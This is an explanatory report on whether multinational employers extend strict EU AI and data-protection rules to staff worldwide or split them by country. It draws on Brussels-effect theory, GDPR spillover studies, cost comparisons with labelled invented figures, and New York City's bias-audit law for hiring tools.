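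- its standards are strict
- the targets of regulation are inelastic, so stricter rules don't drive them away
- the standard is nondivisible, so firms can't cheaply follow it in one place only

Bradford's theory is about companies that sell things. For an employer, the equivalent of market size is the share of staff who work under the strict law. The example firm has 15% of its staff in Germany, while a German manufacturer with one office in Manila might have 95%. The fourth condition is weaker for jobs than for goods, because consumers rarely leave the EU to get a product with fewer safeguards, but an employer can open its next office elsewhere.

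The fifth condition matters most here. According to the Network Law Review, a business that could divide the regulated activity would create separate product lines for the EU and elsewhere. Some activities can't be divided. Two companies can't merge in Asia and stay separate in Europe, for example, so an EU veto stops the merger everywhere. An HR system is usually easier to divide, but a single worldwide ranking for one post is not. If candidates in Berlin and Bangalore are on the same list, the firm can't follow the European rules for only part of it.

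Frankenreiter describes the version of this effect that depends on cost. In his example, a manufacturer sells plastic widgets in two places, and one of them starts to require steel. Steel costs more, and customers in the other place won't pay extra for it. The firm may still switch entirely to steel if running two production lines would cost more than using the more expensive material. Customers in the place without the requirement then get steel widgets, and perhaps higher prices, although they wanted neither.

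A firm might also follow strict rules everywhere because customers like it or because it wants a good reputation, which Frankenreiter calls voluntary compliance. A firm that does so to avoid the cost of a second version will probably stop when software makes a second version cheap. But if it does so because staff in Manila would resent having fewer protections than their German colleagues, cheaper software changes little. Frankenreiter studied American websites and their customers, not employers, and found that most sites limited at least some of the new European protections to Europeans.

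The cost of a second version of software depends on how early in development it splits from the first. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) call an early split "early forking" in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. If a rule changes what data the firm must collect or how it must train the model, the firm needs two models, two sets of tests and two sets of updates. It also loses the advantage of training on everyone's data. A late split can be as simple as turning off a feature or adding a sentence to a screen. When Europe revised its rules on driver assistance in 2018, for example, Tesla used a software update to limit Autopilot there and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

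The other half of the comparison is the cost of giving everyone the strict version. Only costs that grow with the number of people covered count, because the firm has already paid the fixed costs of complying in Germany. Siegmann and Anderljung single out human oversight as a requirement that may need more staff as coverage grows. Applied to an HR AI system, these two distinctions give different answers for different requirements:

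| Requirement | How the firm meets it | Does the cost grow with headcount? | What cost alone favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people that the firm uses AI | Text on a screen | Hardly | One standard, because it misses nobody |
| Train the model on more representative data | A new model | No | One standard |
| Test results by sex | The same report for each country | A little | One standard |
| Have a person review rejections | Staff time | Yes | Separate versions in a large workforce |
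| Don't infer emotions | A setting | No | One standard, unless the feature is worth a lot |

An employer can use one standard for some parts of an AI system and separate versions for others. For example, it can train one model to meet the strictest rules and have people review rejections only where the law requires it.

### A rule for when separate versions pay

The comparison can be written as a simple rule. Let *s* be the yearly saving per worker under the laxer rules, *N* the number of workers outside the strict region, and *F* the yearly cost of maintaining the extra version. Separate versions pay when

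*s* × *N* > *F*

and the firm breaks even when *N* equals *F* divided by *s*. If the saving differs between countries, the firm adds up the savings country by country.

The following figures are invented. Suppose the strict version takes 24 minutes of a reviewer's time per worker each year, and a reviewer costs €20 an hour. The laxer version saves €8 per worker. Suppose also that a second version costs €150,000 a year for testing, legal advice, vendor fees and the staff who track who gets which version. It breaks even at 18,750 workers outside the strict region (€150,000 divided by €8). The example firm has 34,000 people outside Germany, so a second version would save it €272,000 a year in review costs, or €122,000 after subtracting the cost of that version. A firm a tenth of the size would save only €27,200, less than the second version costs, and should give everyone the German version.

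Frankenreiter reaches the same conclusion in general terms. He expects smaller firms to be more likely than large ones to apply the strictest rules everywhere, all else equal. Among firms of equal size, he expects this most from those that do a larger share of their business where the rules are strictest. Both predictions contradict the impression left by Google and Facebook, whose global privacy changes in 2018 are the best-known examples of the Brussels effect.

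The firm should apply the same rule to each further version. A lighter review process for New York and Colorado would cost another €150,000 a year and save at most €32,000 on the 4,000 people there. The firm would do better to put them on one of its two existing versions and add the notices, audits and reviews that their laws require. It needs those additions either way, so their cost doesn't affect the choice.

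The strict version may also forbid features that the firm values. Let *v* be the yearly value of those features per worker, net of their cost. The rule becomes (*s* + *v*) × *N* > *F*. If individual productivity scores were worth €30 a year per handler after costs, a second version would gain the firm €38 per worker and break even at just under 4,000 workers. Most large employers would then want separate versions, even if complying with the strict rules everywhere cost very little.

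But *v* is much harder to estimate than *s*, and it can be negative. Workers who know that the system counts their keystrokes may leave sooner, or type more but complete fewer claims. The vendor's estimate of the benefit is part of its sales pitch. A firm could run the feature for six months with half of its teams in one country, then compare error rates, resignations and completed claims between the two halves before basing a decision on *v*.

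The cost *F* also has a hidden part, which is the risk of giving someone the wrong version. Siegmann and Anderljung treat identifying who is covered as a cost of differentiation, and one that rises with the penalty for a mistake. They expected it to be low for consumer products, because checking a customer's internet address would probably be enough. Employers usually know more about their staff, but the previous section showed how often the recorded address is the wrong fact. If the example firm had a 2% chance each year of an error costing €5 million, it should add €100,000 to *F*. All the figures in this table are invented:

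| Case | Gain per worker | Yearly cost | Break-even | Result for 34,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings on review only | €8 | €150,000 | 18,750 | Separate versions gain €122,000 |
| Savings plus a useful feature (*v* = €30) | €38 | €150,000 | 3,948 | Separate versions gain €1,142,000 |
| Savings, but the feature backfires (*v* = −€5) | €3 | €150,000 | 50,000 | Separate versions lose €48,000 |
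| Savings on review, plus the risk of errors | €8 | €250,000 | 31,250 | Separate versions gain €22,000 |

In the third case, the firm could leave the feature off and return to the first case. In the fourth, the gain of €22,000 is too small to act on, because a slightly higher risk of error would turn it into a loss.

The legal conflicts also make it cheaper to add further differences between countries. The example firm already has to vary its deletion dates and its collection of race data by country, so it needs a reliable record of which laws cover each person, and it can use that record again for the next difference. Siegmann and Anderljung similarly argue that a company that already sells different versions of a product in two markets is more likely to respond to a new EU rule by changing only the EU version.

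The rule leaves out what the choice does to workers. Saving €8 a head also means that each person's case gets 24 minutes less human attention. A firm that takes the interests of its staff in India seriously, or a regulator judging the firm, has to add those interests separately, because they aren't part of the firm's costs.

### What forecasters expected of the AI Act

Siegmann and Anderljung applied this kind of reasoning to the AI Act in August 2022, when it was still a proposal. They expected multinationals to offer some EU-compliant AI products outside the EU, and thought this was particularly likely for certain products, including "some worker management systems". They thought the requirements on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were the most likely to spread. Their list omits human oversight, as the cost rule would suggest.

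They also said a company would be less likely to follow EU rules elsewhere if its industry already differed by region, if it could comply by splitting its product into regional versions late in development, if serving each additional customer cost a lot, or if customers outside the EU didn't see compliance as a sign of quality. Hiring software meets at least some of these conditions, because its customers already need different notices, languages and selection criteria in different countries.

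Brookings, an American research institute, was more sceptical in *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act*, also written before the Act passed. It expected a strong effect on LinkedIn, whose job adverts and candidate recommendations run on one network that is hard to divide by country. It expected little effect on tools that screen CVs using local data, because their developers could follow the EU rules in the EU and adopt them selectively elsewhere. Keeping two versions of code is much easier than building two conveyor belts. Brookings expected an effect somewhere in between for employee-management software used by a global company with European staff. The example firm's task-assignment tool falls into this group.

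The two forecasts differ less than their titles suggest. Siegmann and Anderljung agree with the argument about LinkedIn as far as the rules require changes to a system's foundations, and accept that firms could meet some requirements with shallow changes made only for the EU. Later writing sometimes drops these qualifications. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), for instance, treats it as settled that the Act's requirements spread through firms that adopt the strictest regime.

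Nobody can test the forecast for worker management until the duties on high-risk systems begin in December 2027. The forecast is also mainly about vendors. A vendor with 500 customers can divide the cost of a second version among them, so the price to each employer may be far below the €150,000 in the example. Separate versions will be cheap for employers if vendors include country-specific settings in their products, but if vendors sell a single compliant product, employers will get one standard without having chosen it.

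### Headquarters habits and lawyers' advice

Employers also carry practices abroad for reasons other than legal requirements or the cost of keeping separate versions. The economists Jonas Hjort, Xuan Li and Heather Sarsons, in *Across-Country Wage Compression in Multinationals* (2020), found that many multinationals tie wages at their foreign sites to the level at headquarters. When a higher minimum wage at home raises pay at headquarters, these firms also raise pay abroad. No law requires this, and paying different wages in different countries is easy, so the cost of differentiation can't be the main explanation. The firms may be acting out of a sense of internal fairness or administrative habit.

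The finding is about pay, and settings in HR software may not follow the same pattern. If they do, multinationals apply their headquarters' standard abroad, which is not necessarily the strictest. Horne, Jones and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping The Trends*, a survey by the law firm Paul Hastings, that multinationals often adopt risk-management and technology-governance models developed in the United States, sometimes in tension with local law. An American firm could believe that it applies one high standard everywhere because it audits its tools for bias, and still have no agreement with its German works council.

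Horne and colleagues conclude that uniform global strategies for managing staff are becoming less viable because trade tensions, industrial policy and shifting domestic politics are pushing countries' employment laws further apart. They recommend global frameworks flexible enough to allow real local adaptation. On this view, an employer that applies one strict standard everywhere will keep finding exceptions.

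Argento and colleagues are more optimistic about a common approach. They argue that virtually all data-protection laws share a basic framework, so an employer can work through the same nine questions everywhere:

- the legal basis for using the data
- notice to the people concerned
- proportionality and impact assessments
- transfers across borders
- people's rights over their data
- limits on how much data the firm collects and how long it keeps it
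- accuracy
- security
- contracts with vendors

Their argument covers only data-protection law and predates the AI Act taking effect. They also expect employers to vary the framework by country, so their practical advice is close to that of Horne and colleagues. Both sources come from law firms that advise multinationals, and neither gives figures on how many employers run a uniform system or what it costs them.

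The checklist helps organise the work, but the same question can have incompatible answers in different places. For legal basis, an employer needs four consents in Seoul and something other than consent in Berlin. The retention period is three years in Denver and about six months in Hamburg. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* acknowledges the same limit in the common structure it proposes for AI governance. The structure helps an organisation reuse its evidence in several places, but a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management, doesn't make a system compliant with the AI Act. An employer can use one impact-assessment template in all its countries and still need a local lawyer to complete parts of it.

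## What firms did after the GDPR

When the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, companies with customers in Europe and elsewhere had to choose between one privacy standard for everyone and separate versions for different regions. Researchers have since compared what these companies promised in their privacy policies, what their websites did, and how they answered people who asked for copies of their data. These studies cover customers and website visitors, not employees, so they offer only indirect evidence about HR systems. But they test the theory that firms extend strict rules to everyone because a second version costs too much.

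### Privacy policies for Americans and Europeans

In *Filling the Void*, Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) hand-coded 177 firms' online privacy policies for American and European customers and found that 75% of the firms used the same policy for both. In earlier work, the two law professors had noticed that many firms had rewritten their American policies to match the GDPR, for example by letting users ask for a copy of their data. The strongest predictor of such changes was a physical office in the EU, according to *Catching Spills*, an NYU Law interview with the pair.

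Frankenreiter tracked the privacy policies of 693 websites weekly from November 2017 to October 2019 and found far fewer firms giving Americans European rights. Of these sites, 357 were among the most visited in the United States and had operators outside the EU. The other 336 were popular sites in Germany and Britain, which was still an EU member. In the two weeks around 25 May 2018, the American sites added an average of almost 20% new text to their policies, far more than at any other time. But 133 of the 357 added nothing between April and July, and only 66 rewrote their policies as thoroughly as Google and Facebook did.

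New text in an American site's privacy policy may benefit only its European visitors. Coders therefore read the policies of 246 of the sites and checked each for nine GDPR requirements, such as a right to have data deleted and a stated legal basis for using it. By October 2018, 73 of the 96 European sites met more than half of the requirements. Of the 150 American sites, 52 met more than half for European visitors, but only 10 (6.7%) did so for Americans.

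Firms limited who got the new rights in several ways. Amazon rewrote its European policies but not its American one. Pinterest showed everyone the same text, but limited the listed rights to users in the European Economic Area. In April 2018 Airbnb's policy let any user ask the company to erase their data, but by January 2019 it offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

The two sets of results differ less than they appear to. In Frankenreiter's hand-coded group, 58 of the 150 American sites gave Europeans better terms than Americans. The other 92 (61%) treated both alike, not far from the 75% that Marotta-Wurgler and Davis report. But at least 82 of those 92 promised little to everyone, meeting no more than half of the requirements for any user, so a company's use of a single policy doesn't indicate how strict that policy is.

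The samples also differ. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis chose firms with websites for both markets, whereas many of Frankenreiter's sites may have had little business in Europe and no reason to react. Frankenreiter also examined 67 services that ran separate websites for Americans and Europeans, and 33 of them added noticeably more new text to the European policy than to the American one. These services already maintained two websites, so a second policy took little extra work.

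### Trackers, cookie banners and requests for data

A privacy policy is only a promise, and other researchers have measured what websites do. When a page loads, it usually contacts the servers of outside companies that supply advertising, visitor statistics or videos. Each of these companies can learn something about the visitor, such as an internet address. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, counted these outside connections on 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. They then grouped the sites by the location of the owner and of the audience, and estimated how much the number of connections changed as soon as the GDPR took effect:

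| Website's owner | Website's audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains contacted | Outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Elsewhere | In the EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row is the evidence for a Brussels effect, because the GDPR did not cover those sites. The effect was small and didn't last. These sites contacted about 15 outside domains on average, so a 2.2% fall means roughly one fewer connection for every three sites. By mid-November 2018, they contacted more outside domains than before the GDPR.

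Cookies on these sites also returned to their earlier level, then fell in all four groups after October 2018. Peukert and colleagues suggest that this later fall may have been a response to new versions of Safari and Firefox, which had begun to block many tracking cookies. If so, changes by two browser makers affected people whom the GDPR did not protect. Peukert and colleagues had no group of websites that the GDPR could not have affected, so they can't rule out every other cause of the fall in May. They did find that websites made no similar changes when the EU adopted the regulation in 2016.

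Seven years later, popular websites connected to far fewer trackers when visited from the EU than from elsewhere. In January 2025, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, loaded 525 of the world's most popular sites from computers in ten countries, and could compare 420 of them across all ten. The sites connected to an average of 4.8 trackers from Germany and Spain, 50.5% fewer than the 9.7 from the eight countries outside the EU. The average was highest in the United States, at 11.7.

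Companies were similarly split on cookie banners. Of the 420 sites, 119 (28%) showed a banner in all ten countries, 68 showed one only in Germany and Spain, and 97 showed none anywhere. About 74% of the sites showed a banner when the researchers loaded them from Germany, compared with between 37% and 46% from countries outside the EU. Fewer than four in ten of the roughly 310 companies that showed a banner in Germany showed one in all ten countries.

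Even the 28% may overstate how many sites treated all visitors alike. Yu and colleagues counted any visible notice about data collection as a banner, whatever choices it offered. They also found, in a test of 36 sites, that ignoring the banner instead of accepting it cut tracker connections by 48.5% in Germany but only 21.1% in California, where the law lets companies track people until they opt out.

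Peukert and colleagues measured how websites changed over a few months and found that a little of the change spread beyond the GDPR's reach. Yu and colleagues compared countries at one point in time, so they can't tell whether Americans would have encountered even more trackers without the law. They also studied the world's largest sites, while most of the change Peukert and colleagues found came from less popular ones.

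A third kind of evidence comes from requests for personal data. In *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests* (Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues, 2021), volunteers in the EU and Canada asked 35 multinational airlines and social media companies for copies of their data shortly before the GDPR took effect. The researchers compared the answers with similar studies from 2013 and found that the companies had become better at answering Canadians, even though Canada's federal law had not changed. This test is closer to what matters for an employee because it shows whether companies answer requests from people outside Europe. But five years passed between the two rounds, so growing public concern about privacy could also have contributed to the improvement.

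### How well the cost theory holds up

If the cost theory is right, small firms and firms with a large share of European customers should be the most likely to extend European rules to everyone. Frankenreiter tested both predictions by checking which of the 70 American sites that had strengthened their privacy policies gave Americans and Europeans the same protection.

Neither prediction held. The share of European visitors made no statistically significant difference, and larger sites were more likely to treat everyone alike. Frankenreiter estimates that the probability of doing so would be about 24% for an online shop with about 22 million visits a month and about 40% for one with 113 million.

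This is a serious problem for the theory, though the test has limits. All the sites were among the most visited in the United States, and only a quarter had fewer than 22 million visits a month. Peukert and colleagues studied many smaller sites, which cut their outside connections more than the top 1,000 did. That fits the theory, but it also fits another explanation they offer, that firms cut connections when they can't judge the legal risk their suppliers create. Small firms are probably worse at judging that risk.

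The theory is better at predicting which rules spread. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found that firms were more likely to offer Americans the protections that cost less to provide. Frankenreiter accepts that changes to a website's structure are harder to limit to Europeans than a right to deletion, and that a study of privacy policies could miss such changes. Frankenreiter also cites the legal scholars Meg Leta Jones and Margot Kaminski, who expected companies to extend internal compliance procedures to people outside the EU more readily than they would extend individual rights.

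The cost of separate treatment has probably fallen since 2018. Companies now sell software that selects which cookie banner to show. In Yu and colleagues' tests, 23.6% of page visits contacted a location-lookup address belonging to OneTrust, one of the largest suppliers. Website owners who buy this software can limit the banner to Europe by changing a setting.

Some firms may therefore have used one standard in 2018 only because they were in a hurry. A company with a May deadline can comply faster by changing everything at once and working out later which customers the change needs to cover. Airbnb's change of wording and the quick return of outside connections both fit this pattern. But these are observations of different companies, and none of these studies followed the same firms from 2018 to 2025. An employer that plans to adopt the AI Act's rules everywhere by December 2027 should still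 expect pressure to narrow them in 2028, when someone works out what the rules cost in each country.

### Fines, reputation and in-house lawyers

Larger fines are the most likely reason firms made changes in 2018. European data-protection law had existed since 1995, and Mahieu and colleagues describe the GDPR's requirements as very similar to the old ones. But according to Peukert and colleagues, the GDPR raised maximum fines from between €12,000 and €600,000, depending on the country, to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Firms had two years' notice, yet their websites changed in the weeks around the date when regulators could start to impose those fines. Mahieu and colleagues conclude that the EU's readiness to enforce its rules was the main reason it could influence companies worldwide.

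Comparisons between countries also suggest that enforcement affects how firms respond to privacy law. South Korea's law requires consent before tracking, much like the GDPR, but Yu and colleagues rate its enforcement as medium, with regulators concentrating on a few large cases. They found that 75.9% of popular Korean sites connected to at least one tracker and only 1.8% showed a banner. By March 2026, EU authorities had issued 833 fines, totalling about €3 billion, to companies that lacked a proper legal basis for using data. Enforcement also differs within the EU. Johnson (2024), a review of economic research on the GDPR, reports that several scholars found its effects varied with how strict each national regulator seemed. These are correlations, and countries differ in many other ways.

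Enforcement explains less about why a firm would extend the rules to people the law doesn't cover. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis looked for evidence that firms do this for fear of accidentally applying an American policy to a European and being fined, and found none. Their result doesn't contradict that of Mahieu and colleagues. The threat of fines can push a firm to build a system for answering requests, and once the system exists, the firm may use it to answer Canadians too.

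Reputation may have mattered more in that second decision. Frankenreiter found that dating and adult websites were much more likely than other sites to give everybody the new protections. A dating site with 22 million visits a month would have about an 81% chance of doing so, compared with about 24% for an online shop of the same size. There is no obvious reason a dating site would find it harder than a shop to tell Americans from Europeans, but its customers have clear reasons to care about privacy. Frankenreiter suggests that the largest companies may have had a similar reason, or may have hoped to persuade American politicians that no new law was needed.

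A company that seeks a good reputation may promise more than it delivers. In April 2018, Facebook announced new privacy protections for everyone while moving its users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East from its European company to its American one. It also said it would use facial recognition only if users turned the feature on. It asked Europeans to opt in, but turned it on automatically for many Americans. The US Federal Trade Commission included this discrepancy in the complaint that led to Facebook's $5 billion settlement in 2019.

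The newest explanation, and the hardest to test, is that in-house lawyers spread European practice within a firm. NYU Law quotes Marotta-Wurgler as saying that compliance becomes a bigger deal for the American part of a company when "people in the EU are telling you" that it is. On this account, a firm with an office in Dublin or Frankfurt has European lawyers who write the templates, train their American colleagues and join their calls. The American lawyers then use the European text because it is already written and someone they know has checked it.

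An office in the EU could matter for other reasons, however. The GDPR's establishment test can reach data about people outside the EU, so a firm whose Irish subsidiary helps run its American service may be legally required to give Americans European rights, or may be unsure whether it is. Frankenreiter left services located in the EU out of the American sample for this reason. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis say the link with offices suggests that compliance staff have influence, but they did not observe that influence directly.

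These explanations lead to different predictions. If fear of fines drives a firm, its standards abroad will probably fall if enforcement in Europe weakens. If the firm wants a good reputation, it will focus on the rights that outsiders notice. If its lawyers reuse European documents, staff elsewhere may get good privacy notices without anyone having decided that they should, and could lose them when the European privacy team moves or shrinks.

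### From customers to employees

Firms with an office in the EU were the most likely to extend European terms to customers elsewhere. Every multinational that employs people in Germany has such an office, which is a reason to expect some extension of European terms to staff elsewhere. But an employer usually knows where its staff are, so it can treat them differently by location more easily than a website can with its visitors. If ease of separation were all that mattered, employers would limit European rights to European staff even more often than websites limit them to European visitors.

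Shared systems, however, encourage firms to apply one rule everywhere. The example firm keeps the records of all 40,000 staff in one HR database, with one vendor, one set of passwords and one access list. If the German works council insists that team leaders see only their own teams' scores, the simplest response may be to change the access settings for everyone. The table below compares what firms did for customers with what seems likely for staff. The last column is an inference.

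| Part of the rules | What firms did for customers | What seems likely for staff |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the privacy notice | Three quarters used one policy for the US and the EU | One global notice, with extra paragraphs for some countries |
| Rights that a person must ask to use | Most American sites that strengthened their policies kept some of these for Europeans | Copies and deletion only where local law gives a right to them |
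| Settings that depend on location | About half as many trackers for visitors from the EU | Monitoring features switched on or off by country |
| Parts that everyone shares | A small fall in outside connections everywhere, short-lived outside the EU | The same security, logs and vendor contract for all staff |

The second row matters most because the human reviews and explanations that AI laws require are also rights that people must ask to use. A firm can restrict these rights by country with one sentence in a notice and a country field on a form, without a second version of the software.

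Invented figures illustrate how weak the pressure for a single standard is here. Suppose one worker in 200 asks for a copy of their data each year, and the firm spends ten hours on each request, at €30 an hour, finding the records and removing other people's names. Extending the right to the example firm's 34,000 staff outside Germany would bring 170 more requests and cost €51,000 a year. Checking the country of each request might cost €5,000. The firm would save €46,000 by refusing these requests, and the saving grows with the number of staff.

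A firm might have a stronger reason than the hours involved for not giving all its staff the right to a copy of their data. Customers mostly ask for their data out of curiosity or irritation, but employees often ask during a dispute with their employer. The copy may contain the score that led to a dismissal, or a manager's messages about it, which the employee could use as evidence against the firm. Unless a firm wants its decisions to be open to challenge, it has more to lose by extending the right to staff than a website has by extending it to visitors.

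Restricting by country would also give some people the wrong answer. Team leaders in Berlin rate 300 handlers in Manila, who have GDPR rights over those ratings, but the firm would refuse them based on the country field on the form. The firm could add a field for the manager's location or answer everyone in teams that have any European manager. If managers change often, answering everyone may be simpler than keeping records of their locations accurate.

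Reputation also works differently with employees. Few people choose a job by comparing privacy notices, so an employer has less to gain from strong privacy terms than a dating site does. But employees can compare their treatment with their colleagues', which customers rarely do. A handler in Bangalore who shares a chat channel with the Berlin office will hear that people there received an explanation of their scores. Whether this leads to any change depends on whether the handler can complain safely and how easily the firm can replace people.

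European regulators enforce the GDPR on behalf of employees. In October 2020 Hamburg's data-protection authority fined the clothing retailer H&M about €35 million because managers at its Nuremberg service centre had kept detailed notes on employees' illnesses, families and religious beliefs. H&M apologised, agreed to compensate the staff, and gave the authority a plan for protecting data at that site. A fine like this gives every employer with German staff a reason to comply in Germany, but no direct reason to change its practices in India, where Yu and colleagues found no major enforcement of the new data-protection act.

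### Employee notices and binding corporate rules

The best places to look for direct evidence about staff are the documents multinationals write for them. The GDPR requires an employer to tell its European staff what data it holds about them, why and for how long, and what rights they have. Many groups write one notice for all staff and add sections for particular countries. Such a notice can look like one global standard but work like Pinterest's policy.

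The important sentence in a privacy notice is usually the one that introduces the rights. If it says that every employee may ask for a copy of their data, a handler in Manila can cite it. If it says that employees may have this right "depending on where you work" or "under applicable law", the notice gives that handler nothing beyond Philippine law. The contact details also matter, because a notice that names a privacy officer and a deadline for everyone is more likely to describe a working procedure than one that gives both only for the EU.

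An employer should check that it can do what its global notice promises before publishing it. For example, a drafter in Frankfurt may copy the European rights into the notice without asking the HR team in Manila whether it can answer requests within a month. The Facebook case was about consumers, and an employee would usually have to rely on other rules, such as contract or employment law. Even so, a written promise that the firm ignored would help a dismissed worker's lawyer.

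The GDPR restricts sending personal data out of the EU unless the destination has adequate protection or the sender provides a safeguard. Many firms use the European Commission's standard contract clauses as the safeguard. A corporate group can instead adopt binding corporate rules, an internal code for handling personal data that a data-protection authority must approve under Article 47. The code must bind every company in the group that uses it and give people enforceable rights. The group must also provide training, audits and a way to complain, and one of its companies in the EU must accept liability if a company outside the EU breaks the code.

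A group with such rules has accepted European standards in writing in every country where it handles European data, but it doesn't necessarily apply them to all its staff. In their guidance, regulators ask the group to state whether the rules cover only personal data sent from the EU or all the personal data it processes. In the example firm, the narrower choice would protect a Berlin applicant's record when a recruiter in Manila opens it, but not a Manila applicant's record in the same list. Under the broader choice, the recruiter would have to treat both records in the same way.

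The recruiter might well do so under the narrower rules too, because following two procedures in one list is awkward. This is the best argument for expecting binding corporate rules to help staff outside Europe. Training, audits and habits apply to the people who handle the data, and those people usually handle everyone's. The argument is strongest for confidentiality and security, and weakest for rights that apply only on request.

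Staff outside Europe may also find the broader promise hard to enforce. Frankenreiter notes that customers outside the EU can't usually rely on the GDPR's enforcement system, even when a company treats them like Europeans. Employees in Manila who are covered only because the group chose to include them might have to use an internal complaints procedure run by the same employer. The approval process can take a year or more, so the groups that complete it tend to be large and already have privacy staff in many countries. Their practices, like Google's and Facebook's, are a poor guide to what an average employer does.

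Surveys of privacy officers need similar care. An officer who says that the company applies the GDPR worldwide may mean that it has one security policy, that it uses one privacy notice, or that a handler in Bangalore can have a record deleted. Researchers would learn more by asking how many employees outside the EU requested their data last year, how many received it and how long it took. They would need to ask the same about European staff, because NYU Law reports that firms don't fully comply with the GDPR even in Europe.

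Employees could also repeat what Mahieu and colleagues did with customers. A works council in Berlin and a staff association in Manila could each ask ten members to request their ranking scores from their employer in the same week, then compare how many answers arrived and what they contained. The comparison would show whether the firm applies the single global standard in its notice to both groups. A difference would not prove that the firm had broken any law, since Philippine law may require less.

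## What employers did under New York City's bias-audit law

The best evidence of how firms treat job applicants comes from studies of New York City's Local Law 144. Researchers have searched employers' careers pages for the audits and notices the law requires, interviewed auditors and analysed the audits they could find. State officials have examined the city's enforcement. Almost all of this evidence concerns hiring rather than promotion, and most of it dates from the law's first eighteen months.

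### Which tools the law covers

An employer with jobs in the city needs an audit only if the answer to all four of these questions is yes:

- Does the software predict or classify, using machine learning or a similar technique in which a computer sets at least some of the inputs or their weights?
- Does it produce a simplified output, such as a score, tag, ranking or recommendation?
- Does the employer use it to assess people who have applied for a specific job, or employees who are up for promotion?
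- Does the output "substantially assist or replace" human discretion?

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues note in *Auditing Work* (2024) that the law doesn't cover a scoring formula a recruiter writes by hand, even if its weights are deliberately discriminatory. Nor does it cover software that only transcribes an interview. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the law also expressly excludes spreadsheets, calculators, databases and junk-mail filters, provided they don't steer decisions about people. Employers can also use an unaudited tool to search a bank of CVs or invite people to apply, because those people aren't yet candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

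Most of the difficult cases depend on the fourth question. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the answer is yes only if the output is the sole factor, counts more than any other factor, or is used to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer that gives the score and an interview equal weight therefore seems to fall outside the law, but would fall inside it if it raised the score's weight to 51%. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) also concluded that employers could apparently skip the audit if they used the output in any other way.

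The law may still cover a tool with a low formal weight, because it applies to screening at any stage of hiring. If the example firm's recruiters open only the 50 highest-scoring applications out of 700, the score alone has eliminated the other 650, whatever weight the recruiters give it afterwards. But people outside the firm can't see how its recruiters work. Two employers can buy the same model and describe its role differently, so an audit may protect an applicant at one and not at the other.

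The narrow test was controversial from the start. Groves and colleagues analysed the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules. Civil-society groups often asked the city to drop the words "substantially assist", because employers could use them to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep them, and the city did. Auditors familiar with the law's history told the researchers that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Some of the researchers belonged to groups that had submitted comments, so they weren't neutral in this dispute.

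### What the auditor calculates

The auditor must be independent of the employer and the vendor. Anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool is ineligible, as is anyone who works for either company or has a material financial interest in it. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. The employer is legally responsible for having the audit done, although a vendor may commission one for its customers to use.

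Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for claims-handling jobs at the example firm's Manhattan office, and the tool sends 120 of the men and 66 of the women on to interviews. The auditor calculates:

- men's selection rate: 120 ÷ 400 = 30%
- women's selection rate: 66 ÷ 300 = 22%
- women's impact ratio: 22% ÷ 30% = 0.73

The ratio for men, the benchmark group, is 1. The auditor repeats the calculation for seven categories of race and ethnicity, then for each combination of sex and race or ethnicity. A full audit therefore has 23 ratios. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data but must still report the group's size and selection rate. The audit must also give the number of people whose sex or race the employer doesn't know.

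Some tools score applicants without selecting any. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. This can hide differences in whom the employer selects. If 200 men and 200 women apply and 100 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. If the firm then interviews only the 40 highest scorers, and 30 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, and the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33. The rules don't require the auditor to calculate that second ratio.

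The rules also don't set a pass mark. Federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The women's ratio of 0.73 would fall below that threshold, and selecting six more women would have raised it to 0.8. Under Local Law 144, the employer can publish the 0.73 and keep using the tool. One of the city's worked examples, an audit of a "culture fit" score, includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. But federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply, as the FAQ notes, so a rejected applicant could use the published figure in a lawsuit.

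### Whose applicants count in the audit

The audit normally has to use historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real applicants. The rules don't limit these records to applicants who live in the city or want to work there. According to the FAQ, an employer that limits the data to one region or period should explain why, which suggests that the city expects audits to normally use broader data.

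The choice can change the result a lot. In the example above, the women's ratio for the Manhattan jobs was 0.73. Suppose the firm also used the tool that year for jobs elsewhere in the United States, and it selected 480 of 1,600 men and 510 of 1,700 women, or 30% of each. In the combined data, the selection rate is 30% for men (600 of 2,000) and 28.8% for women (576 of 2,000). The ratio rises to 0.96, and the published summary no longer shows the problem in Manhattan. The firm would still have followed the rules as long as it described the data.

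A firm with few New York applicants may have too little local data to draw firm conclusions about smaller groups, and national data would be more reliable. A careful employer could calculate both the New York and national results, though it only has to publish one.

An audit can pool data from several employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. If there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant result, the auditor may use test data, such as invented applications, but must explain how the data was made. The city sets no standard for statistical significance or test data. Neither the employer nor the auditor may guess people's race or sex, for instance from their names.

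### Publication, notice and penalties

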